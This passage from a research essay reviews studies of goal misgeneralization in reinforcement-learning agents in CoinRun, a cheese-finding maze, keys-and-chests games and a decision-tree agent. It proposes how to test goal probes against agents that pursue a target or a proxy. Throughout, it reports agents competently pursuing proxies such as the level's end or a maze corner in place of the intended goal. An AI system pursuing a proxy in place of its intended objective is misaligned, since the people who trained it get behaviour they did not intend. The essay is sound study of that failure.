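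The invisible coin is a better control. If the agents playing with the visible and invisible coins are equally skilled, they can avoid hazards equally well, and only the coin's visibility differs. Armstrong and colleagues' proposed explanation for their own figures would then not account for the result that Langosco and colleagues report. The percentages from the two papers are not directly comparable. Armstrong and colleagues note that their score is quite different from the earlier one, and that an author of the earlier paper confirmed the difference in baselines.

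In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was visible behind it. This suggests that the agent was indifferent to the coin, but in training the coin was always ahead of it, so even an agent that had learned to approach coins might have no useful response to one on its left. A fairer test would place coins ahead of the agent but off the path it would otherwise take.

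### What the critic values

To test the critic's output separately from the agent's movements, Langosco and colleagues collected 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin visible and some without, and compared the critic's average estimates. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, but the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

The way a critic learns makes this result unsurprising. In this experiment each step of delay multiplied the value of a reward by 0.999, so a reward of 10 that was certain to arrive in 100 steps would be worth

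$$10 \times 0.999^{100} \approx 9.05$$

In training, the critic can estimate the delay almost entirely from the distance to the wall. Once it uses the wall, the coin adds no information, so the critic's errors don't lead the training algorithm to make it use the coin as well.

The test averaged over many images, so it could miss a coin effect that occurs in only a few of them, or positive and negative effects that cancel out. Langosco and colleagues also made attribution maps, which show how strongly a small change in each pixel would change the critic's estimate. The maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. They did occasionally highlight the coin, as well as enemies and buzzsaws (circular saws that kill the agent), and the researchers accept that the coin might still matter somewhat to the critic. The researchers used only the size of each pixel's influence because its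 sign was often hard to interpret, so the maps can't show whether a coin raised or lowered the estimate.

The evidence for some sensitivity to the coin therefore comes mainly from the agent's movements, which the actor controls.

### A wall the agent can pass through

In ordinary CoinRun, moving right and reaching the end wall require the same behavior, even if the coin is somewhere else. To tell these goals apart, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. If the agent's actor pursued what its critic valued most, the agent should stop at the wall or return to it after passing through. The agent reached the permeable wall 114 times and kept going right every time.

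If the 114 cases are independent, this agent's true rate of stopping at the wall is probably below about 2.6%, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. In the episode that Langosco and colleagues show as typical, the critic's estimate peaked around step 35, when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin usually lay in training, but the agent did not stay there.

The actor and critic can disagree in unfamiliar levels because the critic learns to predict a number, while the actor learns which buttons to press. jbkjr and Langosco (2021) point out in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, a forum post about the first version of the paper, that the agent does not use the critic's estimate to choose its actions.

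Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor pursues "move right" and the critic favours "move to the wall". I think the evidence for the critic is stronger, because its estimate falls once the agent has passed the wall. The actor's behaviour is harder to interpret, because an agent that had learned to run to the wall but not to stop there would also pass through it. In training, the level ended as soon as the agent touched the coin beside the wall, so the actor never had to learn what to do after arriving. The experiment does rule out an agent that tries to stay at the wall.

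A goal probe on the shared layers might read the wall's position because the critic uses it. On permeable-wall levels, the probe would then match the critic's value estimates but wrongly predict where the agent goes. A researcher could check for this by fitting separate probes to the actor's and critic's own layers.

If the agent learned to move right, a probe that outputs a position can't represent its goal, because "right" is a direction. If the agent follows neither the coin's position nor the position of the end of the level, the target weight does not describe its goal. In that case, a probe that predicts the next few movements may be more informative than one that predicts a destination.

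#### Which proxies can a test separate?

Moving the coin separates it from everything that stays at the end of the level, but doesn't separate those other things from each other. To show that "wall" and "right" were different proxies, someone had to think of building the permeable wall. "Wall" may itself be several features: a tall vertical surface facing left, the boundary of the level, or the place where the coin used to be. Putting a similar wall in the middle of a level would separate the first from the other two. Moving right also always meant moving away from the starting point. Starting the agent in the middle of a level, with open ground on both sides, would separate those two.

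Even naming the proxy can be difficult, as in Keys and Chests, another game in the 2021 paper. The agent moves through a maze and earns reward for opening chests, each of which uses up a key. Koch and colleagues trained it with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it with twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. The researchers described its objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. A commenter on the forum post, adamShimi, suggested describing it as collecting all the keys, then opening all the chests. The two descriptions call for different scoring rules, and the first is too vague to specify one.

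Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a check that depends on having such a rule. A low score on the intended target could mean that a policy was pursuing a proxy or that it had become incompetent, so they also scored each policy on the proxy in distinguishing levels, without using that score in training. The proxy scores suggested that the policies were still capable enough to pursue the proxy. This is good evidence for the proxy they chose, but the check would not have revealed another proxy that earns a similar score on the same levels.

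### What can a CoinRun network detect?

In their forum post, jbkjr and Langosco also looked inside a CoinRun network, using the tools from an earlier interpretability study. The researchers in that study had trained a network on ordinary levels with the coin at the end.

The earlier study broke the activations of one middle layer into a small number of directions, then found the images that activated each direction most strongly. Some directions responded to coins, some to buzzsaws or enemies, and one to long walls facing left. The critic's estimate generally rose when a coin appeared. In one case the network seems to have detected a curved, yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, as a coin, and the estimate rose briefly from 95% to 98%.

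The researchers tested some of these labels by editing the network's weights. When they removed the buzzsaw direction before the next layer could use it, the share of levels that the agent failed because of a buzzsaw rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while other failures hardly changed. With the buzzsaws completely invisible, the agent failed 32.20% of levels that way, so the edited network must have kept some other way of detecting them. The researchers made a similar edit for enemies moving left but published no such edit for the coin, so the evidence that the network used the buzzsaw direction is stronger than the evidence that it used the coin direction.

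The original version of the game paints two small squares in the corner of the screen to show the agent's speed. The direction labelled "coin" also responded strongly when one of these squares was white, which meant the agent was moving right at full speed. A probe that relied on this direction could respond to both the coin and the agent's rightward movement.

The study also describes how the coin and wall can become entangled in the critic, since both appear at the end of every level. If the critic's estimate should rise by 2% when the end comes into view, the network could add 1% for the coin and 1% for the wall, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. The total is the same in training, so a positive contribution from the coin on ordinary levels does not show how the critic will respond to a coin without the wall.

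#### The same network with the coin elsewhere

jbkjr and Langosco first checked that this network misgeneralized too. Its agent also ignored a moved coin unless it ran into it by accident, even though the tools had shown the coin raising the critic's estimate on ordinary levels.

They then applied the tools to levels with randomly placed coins, where the coin generally no longer raised the critic's estimate. Only one direction had clearly responded to coins on ordinary levels, but several did on the new ones, and some of these also responded to buzzsaws or coloured ground. The researchers called these results somewhat inconclusive, but thought that the way the network detects coins depends on the surroundings. Over one whole episode, the critic's estimate may have reacted to the coin, but it reacted far more strongly when the agent was about to reach the right-hand wall.

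The most detailed criticism came from Jacob Hilton, the main contributor to the earlier study, in a comment on the post. He had no doubt that the agent was "best described as trying to get to the end of the level". His objections concerned the evidence from inside the network:

- The network had trained on the original version of CoinRun, but the moved-coin levels came from a later version without the squares that show speed. The images were therefore less familiar than the researchers had realised.
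- They had used the moved-coin levels both to select the important directions and to measure how each direction affected the critic. The original coin direction might still have had some effect, too weak for the method to select it. Hilton suggested selecting the directions on ordinary levels and measuring their effects on the new ones.
- If the coin direction did have less effect, the earlier layers might be activating it less, or the later layers might be giving it less weight. He thought both were probably happening.
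- The example images show only the strongest activations of each direction. A direction that responds weakly to coins can therefore look like a coin detector.

The first objection is especially serious because the coin direction had responded to one of the missing squares, so a change in that direction might have had nothing to do with the coin's position. Hilton's suggested remedy follows the same principle as choosing a probe's layer on non-distinguishing levels.

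No one in the thread replied to Hilton. In another comment, adamShimi asked whether the researchers had followed the critic's estimate through more than one episode. The later test with 950 images largely answers that question. It also avoids Hilton's second objection, because it compares the critic's estimates directly, without anyone having to select directions. It doesn't show whether the layers below the critic still represent the coin.

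### The missing probe study

No published study appears to have fitted a goal probe on CoinRun levels with the coin at the end, then scored the frozen probe on levels with the coin elsewhere. The existing experiments measure the agent's behaviour and the critic's output, and the forum post examines directions that researchers selected with other tools. None of them gives a target weight for the coin.

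The study would need fairly few resources. Koch and colleagues trained each agent in about 30 hours on one graphics processor, and the code for the modified game and the earlier study's trained networks are public. The researcher would need to use the same version of the game throughout.

The screen follows the agent, so she would also do better to label positions relative to the agent than by column from the start of the level. She should place the new coins close enough to the wall for both coin and wall to be visible, and ahead of the agent, since neither the network nor the probe would have been trained on coins to the agent's left.

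The existing evidence isn't enough to predict the result. The network can detect both coins and long walls, but nobody has measured which of the two a probe for their shared position would mainly use. If coin detection depends on the wall being nearby, the probe might also fail on the new levels, and the researcher would have no meaningful target weight to report.

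## What happened when the cheese was moved in the maze?

When researchers moved the cheese out of the top-right corner of a maze, an agent that had always found it there still went to the corner. Mini and colleagues studied a network that had found the cheese anywhere in a small region around the corner. That network went to the cheese in some mazes and towards the corner in others, so a probe that reads its goal would have to predict which it chooses in a given maze.

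### Cheese in one corner

Abdel Sadek and colleagues credit Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, with the idea for a navigation task that uses a location as the proxy. Langosco and colleagues ran the task in Maze, a game in which a mouse has to find cheese. A program generates a new maze for each level, and in the original game the cheese can be anywhere. The researchers trained an agent with the cheese always in the upper right corner, then tested it with the cheese in random places. The agent ignored the cheese and went to the upper right corner. Langosco and colleagues plot the agent's performance but don't state how often it missed the cheese.

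The maze suits a goal probe better than CoinRun does in one respect. The corner is a place rather than a direction like CoinRun's "right", and the image shows the whole maze at every step, so the cheese and the corner are both always in view.

The probe's label needs care, though, because if the corner never moves on the screen, a probe can give the right answer without using the activations. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' version of the game, which uses the top-left corner, has this problem because its mazes are all the same size. In the game that Langosco and colleagues used, mazes range from 3×3 to 25×25 squares, and wall fills the rest of a 25×25 grid. The corner moves, but only along a diagonal, because in a bigger maze it is further right and further up by the same number of squares. A probe trained to read how far right the cheese is could instead learn to read how far up it is. With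 the cheese 8 squares to the right of the centre and 2 above it, such a probe might output 2, which would look like a failure even though the probe follows the cheese.

### Cheese near the corner

Langosco and colleagues trained fifteen maze networks. The first trained with the cheese always in the top-right corner square, the second with it in a random free square of the top-right 2×2 region, and so on up to 15×15. Mini and colleagues mainly studied the 5×5 network, which has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers.

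This network's training therefore only partly separated the cheese, its intended target, from the corner. An agent that went to the corner square and stayed there would have missed the cheese in most mazes, but one that went to the corner region and then looked for the cheese would always have found it. In the smallest mazes, that region covered the whole maze. So the network had to use the cheese's location, at least for the last few steps. Training with the cheese placed anywhere in the maze would have separated the cheese from the corner more thoroughly.

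A rough calculation shows how closely the two were still linked. Suppose that the twelve maze sizes (3, 5, 7 and so on up to 25) are equally common, and that the cheese is equally likely to be in any of the five right-hand columns. Then the corner's column has a variance of (12² − 1)/12 ≈ 11.9, and the cheese's offset from the corner adds (5² − 1)/12 = 2. A probe that read only the corner would account for

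$$\frac{11.9}{11.9 + 2} \approx 0.86$$

of the variation in the cheese's column. It could look respectable on the training mazes without responding to the cheese at all. The remaining 14% does give the fitting method a reason to use the cheese's own position if the activations contain it.

### Where the two paths part

The mazes have no loops, so there is only one shortest path between any two squares. The mouse's paths to the cheese and to the corner usually share a first stretch, and the square where they separate is called the decision square. If the cheese lies on the way to the corner, the maze has no decision square, and the mouse's route doesn't show whether it is heading for the cheese or the corner.

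Mini and colleagues ran the agent once in each of 10,000 random mazes. They discarded the mazes without a decision square and those with the cheese in the top-right 5×5 region, which left 5,239. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, much more often than the fixed-corner result would suggest, even though it had never been rewarded for reaching cheese so far from the corner in a large maze. In some mazes it reached neither the cheese nor the corner.

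To find out what the choice depends on, they fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability:

$$P(\text{cheese}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_1 d_1 + \beta_2 d_2 + \beta_3 d_3)}}$$

Here d₁ is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, d₂ is the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and d₃ is the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. They repeated the fit ten times, each time on a random 80% of the mazes, and scored each fit on the remaining mazes.

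| Prediction based on | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always guessing "cheese" | 71.4% |
| Steps from decision square to cheese | 75.4% |
| Straight line from decision square to cheese | 76.1% |
| Straight line from cheese to corner | 77.3% |
| All three distances | 82.4% |
| These and three more distances between the cheese and the corner or its region | 84.1% |

All three coefficients were negative, so the agent is less likely to reach the cheese as any of the three distances grows. The distance from the cheese to the corner matters most. Removing it lowers accuracy to 75.9%, while removing either of the others lowers it by less than one percentage point. The cheese evidently attracts the agent more when it is close to where it was during training.

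Part of this effect could be an artefact, because the researchers recorded whether the agent reached the cheese during the episode, not which way it turned at the decision square. An agent that went to the corner region and wandered about would find nearby cheese more often than distant cheese. A longer path also gives the agent more chances to make a mistake. If it took the right step 98% of the time and never recovered from a mistake, it would complete a 10-step path 82% of the time and a 30-step path only 55% of the time, even if it wanted the cheese equally in both cases. However, Mini and colleagues show a pair of mazes in which a longer path to the cheese changed the network's action probabilities, making the agent far less likely to pursue the cheese.

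### Why would a straight line matter?

Because of the walls, a place three squares away can take twenty steps to reach. For an agent that maximised its reward, only the number of steps would matter, and only slightly. With the same small penalty for delay as in CoinRun, twenty extra steps would reduce the reward's value by about 2%. Such an agent would have no reason to prefer the corner.

The straight-line distance to the cheese still helped predict the agent's behaviour after the regression controlled for the number of steps. If the cheese is the same number of steps away in two mazes, the agent is more likely to reach it in the maze where it is closer in a straight line. Mini and colleagues conclude that visual proximity triggers the agent's pursuit of cheese, although the agent sees the whole maze and could in principle work out the path.

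This finding is less secure than the other two:

- Leaving the straight-line distance out lowers the accuracy only from 82.4% to 81.7%.
- The two distances from the decision square to the cheese overlap heavily, which makes it hard for a regression to divide the credit between them. Mini and colleagues say that the sign of the coefficient never changed in 2,000 refits on six distances. But their table for that regression gives it as positive, and their table for the three distances as negative. One of the signs may be a misprint.
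- They repeated the regression on the thirteen networks trained with regions of 3×3 or larger, using about 550 mazes for each. The coefficient for steps was negative every time, and so was the one for the distance from cheese to corner. The straight-line coefficient from the decision square was negative in nine networks, zero in three and positive in one.

They are themselves more cautious about this distance than about the number of steps, but suspect that both affect the agent's decisions.

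### What a probe of the chosen goal has to beat

Mini and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, but their figures imply that a probe said to read which goal this network has chosen should predict the choice better than the distances do, not just better than chance. A probe that always output the cheese's location would agree with the agent's behaviour in 71.4% of these mazes without reading any choice. Predictions based only on distances measured in the maze reach 82.4%, or 84.1% with six distances.

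The researcher could add the probe's reading to the regression as a predictor and check whether accuracy improves on held-out mazes. With a fifth of the 5,239 mazes held out, the standard error of an accuracy near 82% is about 1.2 percentage points, so a probe that scored 84% on a different set of mazes would not clearly be more accurate. She should compare the two predictions on the same mazes.

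She should also take the reading at the start of the maze, before the mouse's position reveals the answer. She shouldn't expect 100% accuracy, because the network outputs probabilities and the agent's action is drawn at random from them. If the agent turns towards the cheese with a probability of 0.8, no probe can predict the turn correctly more than 80% of the time. Comparing the reading with the probability instead of the action would avoid this limit.

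If the probe reads the chosen goal, its target weight should be near 1 in mazes where the agent goes for the cheese and near 0 in mazes where it goes for the corner.

This network has no memory, so it computes each action from the current image and can't make a choice at the start and keep it. Even if a probe predicted the outcome better than the distances do, it would still be unclear whether the probe had found an internal state that stands for "going for the cheese" or had picked up other features of the maze that influence the outcome, such as the number of junctions.

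### How far out of its way will the agent go?

The regression treats the outcome as all or nothing. Researchers planning experiments on what agents come to value have proposed a more graded measure, based on detours. The experimenter gives the agent several things it might value, placed so that going toward one takes it away from another, and varies how far away each one is. If the agent goes out of its way for something, it must value it to some extent.

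In a maze without loops, fetching cheese that lies k steps off the route to the corner adds 2k steps, there and back. The experimenter could increase k until the agent fetches the cheese in only half of the mazes, and use that k as a measure of how strongly the cheese attracts the agent. She would have to let the episode continue after the agent eats the cheese, because the ordinary game ends there, before the agent can reach the corner. Replacing the cheese with an unfamiliar object would show how much of the detour is due to cheese in particular.

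However, how long a detour the agent will make for cheese depends on where the cheese is. In one maze it made a detour of four squares for cheese on its way to the top right, and in another it passed up cheese two squares from its starting point. The regression also suggests this dependence, so the experimenter would need to measure the acceptable detour separately at different distances from the corner.

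### Channels that follow the cheese

Mini and colleagues also looked for activations inside the network that tracked the cheese's location. They chose a layer about halfway through the network, whose 32,768 activations form 128 channels of 16×16 numbers. Each channel shows how strongly one learned pattern is present in each part of the image, so it works like a coarse map of the maze. The researchers put the cheese in different places in the same maze and plotted the channels. In channel 55, a patch of positive numbers moved with the cheese. By visual inspection, they found 11 channels that tracked the cheese.

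Inspecting the channels involved no labels or fitted weights, unlike fitting a probe, so there was no set of equally good solutions to choose from. The cheese moved while the corner stayed in place, so a patch of activation that moved with the cheese can't be a response to the corner. But inspection gives no accuracy on held-out mazes, and whether a channel "tracks" the cheese is a matter of judgement. It also finds only what is visible in a single channel, while a probe can combine weak signals from many. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a later study of an agent with several targets, found no such specialised channels, so inspecting them one by one might have missed information in the network.

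The search also doesn't show the target weight. The researchers were looking for channels that track the cheese, and the other 117 channels may contain a stronger signal for the corner. A probe fitted on the network's training mazes might mostly read that signal.

The channels follow the cheese to places where it never was in training. This isn't very surprising, because a detector in a convolutional layer that learned to respond to cheese near the corner will respond to it elsewhere too. If channel 55 also marks the cheese in the mazes where the agent ignores it, then using the channel to predict the agent's goal is no better than always guessing "cheese". Mini and colleagues then changed the agent's route by editing these channels, which is evidence about what the network uses.

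### Trained probes on maze networks

No published work seems to have scored a trained goal probe on these networks in mazes where the cheese is away from the corner. The closest work is *Exploring Shard-like Behavior*, a course project on the same network with the 5×5 region. The project used mazes without inner walls and trained probes on every combination of mouse and cheese positions, with no cheese in half of the examples. Probes for the presence of cheese were perfect in most layers and about 90% accurate at the actor's output. In the layer where Mini and colleagues found their channels, a single activation was enough for high accuracy. A probe trained on 10,000 activations from that layer accounted for 98% of the variation in the straight-line distance between mouse and cheese.

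The cheese nevertheless affected the mouse's movements only when it was nearby. The author had expected probes on the later layers to lose track of distant cheese, but they didn't. So the network carries information about distant cheese that has almost no effect on what the agent does. Because the data for these probes had cheese in positions all over the maze, the results don't show whether a probe's reading would depend more on the cheese or on the corner. In the empty mazes, the mouse also headed for the top-right corner only when it was near other edges and corners, and showed no clear direction in the middle, so "go to the corner" may be too simple a description of the proxy. *Exploring Shard-like Behavior* presents its findings as starting points for further work, not as conclusive evidence.

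*Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (2024) reports probes on a different kind of maze network. The researchers trained them on 2,000 mazes with cheese at one particular position and 2,000 without any cheese, and reached about 99% accuracy in the main layers. They call these position probes, but a probe that detected cheese at any position would do just as well, because no maze in the set has cheese anywhere else. The training data therefore doesn't separate the cheese's position from its presence, just as the coin wasn't separated from the end of the level.

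The missing test could start with the network trained with cheese only in the corner square, which did not pursue cheese outside the top-right region. In that maze the corner moves only along a diagonal, a problem that another game from Langosco and colleagues would avoid. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in the maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those in which it had to pass through the line to reach the gem. A probe fitted on the yellow line's position would have to work all over the maze, and its readings in the mazes with the gem and the red line would show whether it tracks colour or shape.

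## Which comparison agents does the test need?

The test needs some agents that pursue the target and others that pursue the proxy. Researchers must establish, without using the probe, which one each agent pursues. A target weight of 0.1 fits a CoinRun agent that runs past the moved coin, but a faulty probe that gave 0.1 for every agent would produce the same result.

Researchers can find out what an agent pursues by watching it on distinguishing levels or, for a few very simple agents, by reading its rule for choosing actions. The agent's training history is weaker evidence, because an agent that sometimes saw the coin away from the wall may still have learned to run to the wall.

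### Moving the target in some training levels

Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents, varying how often the coin had a random position during training. They recorded how often each agent died or got stuck on levels like those in its training, and how often it missed the coin and went to the end on levels with randomly placed coins. Randomising the coin's position in just 2% of training levels (about 2,000 levels, if these agents had the usual 100,000) made the second failure much rarer, and more randomisation reduced it further.

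The maze agents trained with cheese regions from size 1 to size 16 form a second series. Agents trained with larger regions did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but they still used the location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

If a goal probe is valid, its target weight should rise along each series. No published work appears to have tested this prediction. The researcher would fit a new probe for each agent, using the same layer and preparing the activations in the same way, and compare the target weight with how often that agent goes to the target on distinguishing levels. In the maze series, she should fit every probe on mazes with the cheese in the corner square, whatever region the agent trained on. If she used each agent's own training mazes, the wider regions would help the probe, as well as the agent, to separate cheese from corner, and the target weight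 could rise even if the networks were all the same.

A flat line would be strong evidence against the probe, but a rising line would be weaker evidence for it. Training with moved coins can make the network both pursue the coin and represent it more strongly, and the target weight might rise only because of the stronger representation. To separate these explanations, the researcher also needs agents that had similar training but pursue different things.

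### How many moved targets are enough?

The CoinRun series has a gap between 0% and 2%, where most of the change seems to happen. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried much smaller shares in three grid games of their own. For each game they wrote one program that generates non-distinguishing levels and another that generates mostly distinguishing ones, then mixed the two:

$$\Lambda_\alpha^{\text{Train}} = (1-\alpha)\,\Lambda_{\neg\text{Distg}} + \alpha\,\Lambda_{\text{Distg}}$$

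Here each Λ is a distribution of levels, and α is the share of levels from the distinguishing generator. α ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with additional agents trained at 0% and 100%. The table's last column gives the approximate α at which ordinary training, which draws levels from this fixed mixture, stopped producing agents that pursued the proxy.

| Game | Target | Proxy | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
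| Cheese in the corner | Cheese | Top-left corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese | Dish | 1% |
| Keys and chests | Opening chests | Collecting keys | 10% |

The 2% threshold from CoinRun therefore doesn't apply to every environment. A researcher who moved the cheese in 2% of a maze agent's training mazes and assumed that the agent now pursued cheese could easily mislabel her comparison agent.

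Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured each agent's target and proxy scores on 256 distinguishing levels, and used 256 non-distinguishing levels to check that it was capable. The proxy score is harder to interpret in the corner game than in the dish game, where reaching either object ends the episode. In the corner game, only the cheese ends an episode early, so a mouse that passes through the corner on its way to the cheese earns both rewards. Some levels are impossible because walls enclose the cheese, so the realistic maximum is the score of the agents trained at 100%.

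The dish game would also suit a position probe better, because the cheese and dish share a new random position in each non-distinguishing level, whereas the corner never moves. Its drawback is that the agent's input contains six copies of the dish's position and one of the cheese's. The researchers added the extra copies to encourage agents to rely on the dish, but the copies may also make the dish's signal dominate a probe whatever the agent pursues.

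#### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

The main purpose of their study was to test another way of choosing training levels, based on regret. An agent's regret on a level is the best possible score minus its own:

$$G^R(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - V^R(\pi;\theta)$$

An agent that ignores the cheese has low regret when the cheese is in the corner and high regret when it is elsewhere. A training method that favours high-regret levels will therefore show the agent more levels with the cheese outside the corner, until the agent learns to go for the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an ideal version of this method would work. A policy that is optimal on every level has no regret anywhere, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. If training gets within ε of zero, the agent's expected score in deployment is within ε of the best possible, because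 its regret there can't exceed its worst-case regret. The proof assumes that the agent observes the whole level and that deployment levels come from the same space that the method searches.

They tested two practical methods. One keeps 4,096 levels with high estimated regret and trains the agent on them repeatedly. The other also makes similar levels by editing these, for example by moving a wall. In the corner game, both methods produced agents that pursued the cheese at a share of 1%, where ordinary training did not. When a program calculated the best possible score exactly, the editing method remained robust in all three games at every positive share they tried. When the editing method instead estimated that score from the agent's best past result, it did worse than ordinary training in keys and chests. An agent used to plentiful chests rarely gets a high score by chance when chests are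 scarce, so the estimated regret was too low.

These agents could provide the comparison that the graded series lacks. At 1% in the corner game, an ordinary agent and a regret-trained agent drew on the same mixture of levels but learned to pursue different things. Their experience still differed, because the regret-trained agent trained on moved cheese more often. The researcher should record the share of distinguishing levels each agent actually trained on, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues did. Training one agent for either cheese game takes 40 to 80 minutes on a single graphics processor, so training large sets of agents is practical.

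One of their checks allows a comparison within a single agent. They used 122 levels with the same walls and starting point, and put the cheese in a different place in each. Some agents that did well in general had blind spots, places where they failed to collect the cheese. A researcher could see whether the probe's reading moves towards the corner in those levels. Differences in training could not explain such a change, because the agent's weights are the same in every level. She would first have to check that the agent went to the corner and did not just get stuck.

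### Training the same agent again

What an agent pursues depends on both its training settings and the run's random seed, a number that fixes the network's initial weights and the sequence of training levels.

In the yellow-line maze, the agent chose the yellow gem over the red line in 89% of 102 trials, so the standard error is about three percentage points. More trials would make this estimate more precise for that agent, but would not show what a newly trained agent would choose.

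Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) investigated the choice in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, using more than 1,000 agents and over 10 million episodes. The game shrinks each image from 512×512 to 64×64 pixels before the agent receives it, and they found that this erased lines about half of the time but gems only about 20% of the time. Some of the apparent preference for the gem may therefore have come from lines the agent could not see. They made a simpler game with 5×5 mazes, no dead ends, and lines and gems in matching pure colours. The first agent they trained still preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

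They then trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, and tested each on the same 1,000 levels. To measure how often agents reached an object by accident, they made one object invisible and found that an agent stepped on it in about 20% of levels on its way to the other. They therefore treated choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference. Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, but several equally capable agents had no preference. When the line was green instead of red, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem.

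Ramanauskas and Şimşek trace this to how computers store colour. An image consists of three grids of numbers, called channels, for red, green and blue. Yellow is red plus green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either channel. A yellow gem and a green line both show up in the green channel, and the line also has the familiar shape. Only the gem shows up in the red channel. An agent that relies on green would therefore tend to choose the green line, and one that relies on red would choose the gem. Nothing in the task favours one channel over the other, but background textures may have influenced which one the agents used. With black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines looked much more alike, and agents given a choice between a red line and a green line split roughly evenly.

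The channel explanation is incomplete. An agent's preference for green lines over red ones accounted for only 56% of the variation in its preference for the yellow gem over the red line. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape. The natural description of the original agent's proxy, "goes for yellow", would have predicted many of these choices wrongly.

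Some behaviour is also very rare. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. If such agents occur once in 500 training runs, a researcher who trains 20 has about a 4% chance of seeing one and would need to train roughly 1,500 for a 95% chance.

For a probe study, each agent is therefore one data point, no matter how many levels the researcher runs it on. To be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, a correlation between target weight and pursuit across independently trained agents has to exceed about 0.71 with eight agents, or about 0.44 with 20.

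Variation between seeds is also useful because it produces agents with the same training settings but different preferences. The researcher could fit a probe on levels with the yellow line, freeze it, and run it on levels with a green line and a yellow gem. A valid probe's reading should be closer to whichever object the agent chooses. However, agents that rely on the red channel may barely detect the green line. A probe could then predict their choice correctly just because the gem is the only object whose position reaches the layer it reads. A harder test would use agents shown to detect both objects, such as those that reach either one quickly when it is alone in the maze.

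### When the proxy is also a means

In CoinRun, reaching the wall has no value once the coin is elsewhere, whereas an agent needs a key for every chest it opens. An agent that cares only about chests will still spend much of its time fetching keys, so a probe that reads "heading for a key" may be correct even when the agent has the intended goal.

The keys-and-chests agent from Langosco and colleagues collected more keys than it needed. It also sometimes got distracted by the keys it already held, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the episode trying to collect them. The researchers suggest that keys were an attractive proxy partly because they gave more frequent feedback than chests.

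Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents on levels with 3 keys and 10 chests and tested them on levels with 10 keys and 3 chests. The training levels are only approximately non-distinguishing, since an agent that values keys for their own sake sometimes fetches one too early and loses a little reward to the delay. Agents learned to over-collect keys anyway. The researchers found a proxy reward hard to define here, so they reported the average number of keys the mouse was carrying. With only 3 chests in a test level, carrying more than 3 keys suggests the agent is collecting too many.

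A probe study should likewise score the steps where pursuing keys and pursuing chests lead to different moves. Once the agent holds as many keys as there are chests left, another key is useless, and an agent pursuing chests should head for a chest. Before that point, a probe output of "key" is consistent with either goal. The formula for the target weight is written for one target and one proxy, but these levels contain several of each, so a probe that predicts whether the agent will next go to a key or a chest would fit the game better.

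The researcher can work out the best order for collecting keys and opening chests on each level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues find the best possible score by comparing 21,600 orders in which the mouse could collect three keys and open three chests. The best order shows when an extra key is worth a short detour, so the researcher would not mistake sensible planning for pursuit of the proxy. An agent trained on enough levels of both kinds could serve as the comparison agent that pursues chests, provided its behaviour on new levels stays close to the best order.

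### An agent whose rule is readable

If an agent is a decision tree, researchers can read its rule directly instead of inferring it from behaviour. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the observation, such as whether there is lava in the next square, and each sequence of answers leads to an action. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) presents SYMPOL, a method that trains a tree as the actor and an ordinary neural network as the critic. SYMPOL's trees averaged about 50 nodes after pruning. Marton's doctoral thesis, *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), which also covers SYMPOL, contrasts this with an earlier method whose trees had 1,000 nodes.

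The researchers trained a tree on DistShift, a small grid world in which the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The tree solved the task consistently, but when they read it, they found that it had learned to keep an empty square on its left, which amounts to following the wall, and not to step into lava. It had not learned to go around lava or look for the goal. As they expected from the rule, the agent got stuck when they moved the goal or the lava. Neural-network agents failed in the same way, but nobody could have read the reason from their weights. After retraining with random positions, the tree included a rule for recognising the goal and stepping into it, and it solved the new levels.

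*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* presents this as goal misgeneralization. Under the definition from Langosco and colleagues, it looks more like a capability failure, since the agent got stuck instead of competently going somewhere else. The case is still instructive because the tree's rule did not refer to the corner, which was the obvious proxy. A probe study that compared only the goal's position with the corner's would have left out the proxy this agent used.

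The tree itself has no layers of activations, so a goal probe can't be fitted to it. One might instead train a neural agent, approximate it with a tree, and take the tree's rule as the agent's. In the SYMPOL paper's tests, trees made this way often earned much less reward than the networks they were copied from. On DistShift the copied trees did as well as the network, but an equal score in one fixed layout doesn't show that the two follow the same rule.

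Copying in the other direction seems more promising. A researcher could train one neural network to imitate the wall-following tree and another to imitate the retrained tree, which would give her two networks with activations to probe. Each tree gives an action for any observation, so she could include levels with moved goals in the training and measure how closely each network follows its tree there. The networks might compute their actions differently from the trees, so this would test the probe against a known rule of behaviour, not a known inner goal. She would also need a different game or a wider view, because the DistShift agent sees only a 3×3 grid of squares and the goal is usually outside it.

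## What does a probe on the raw observation rule out?

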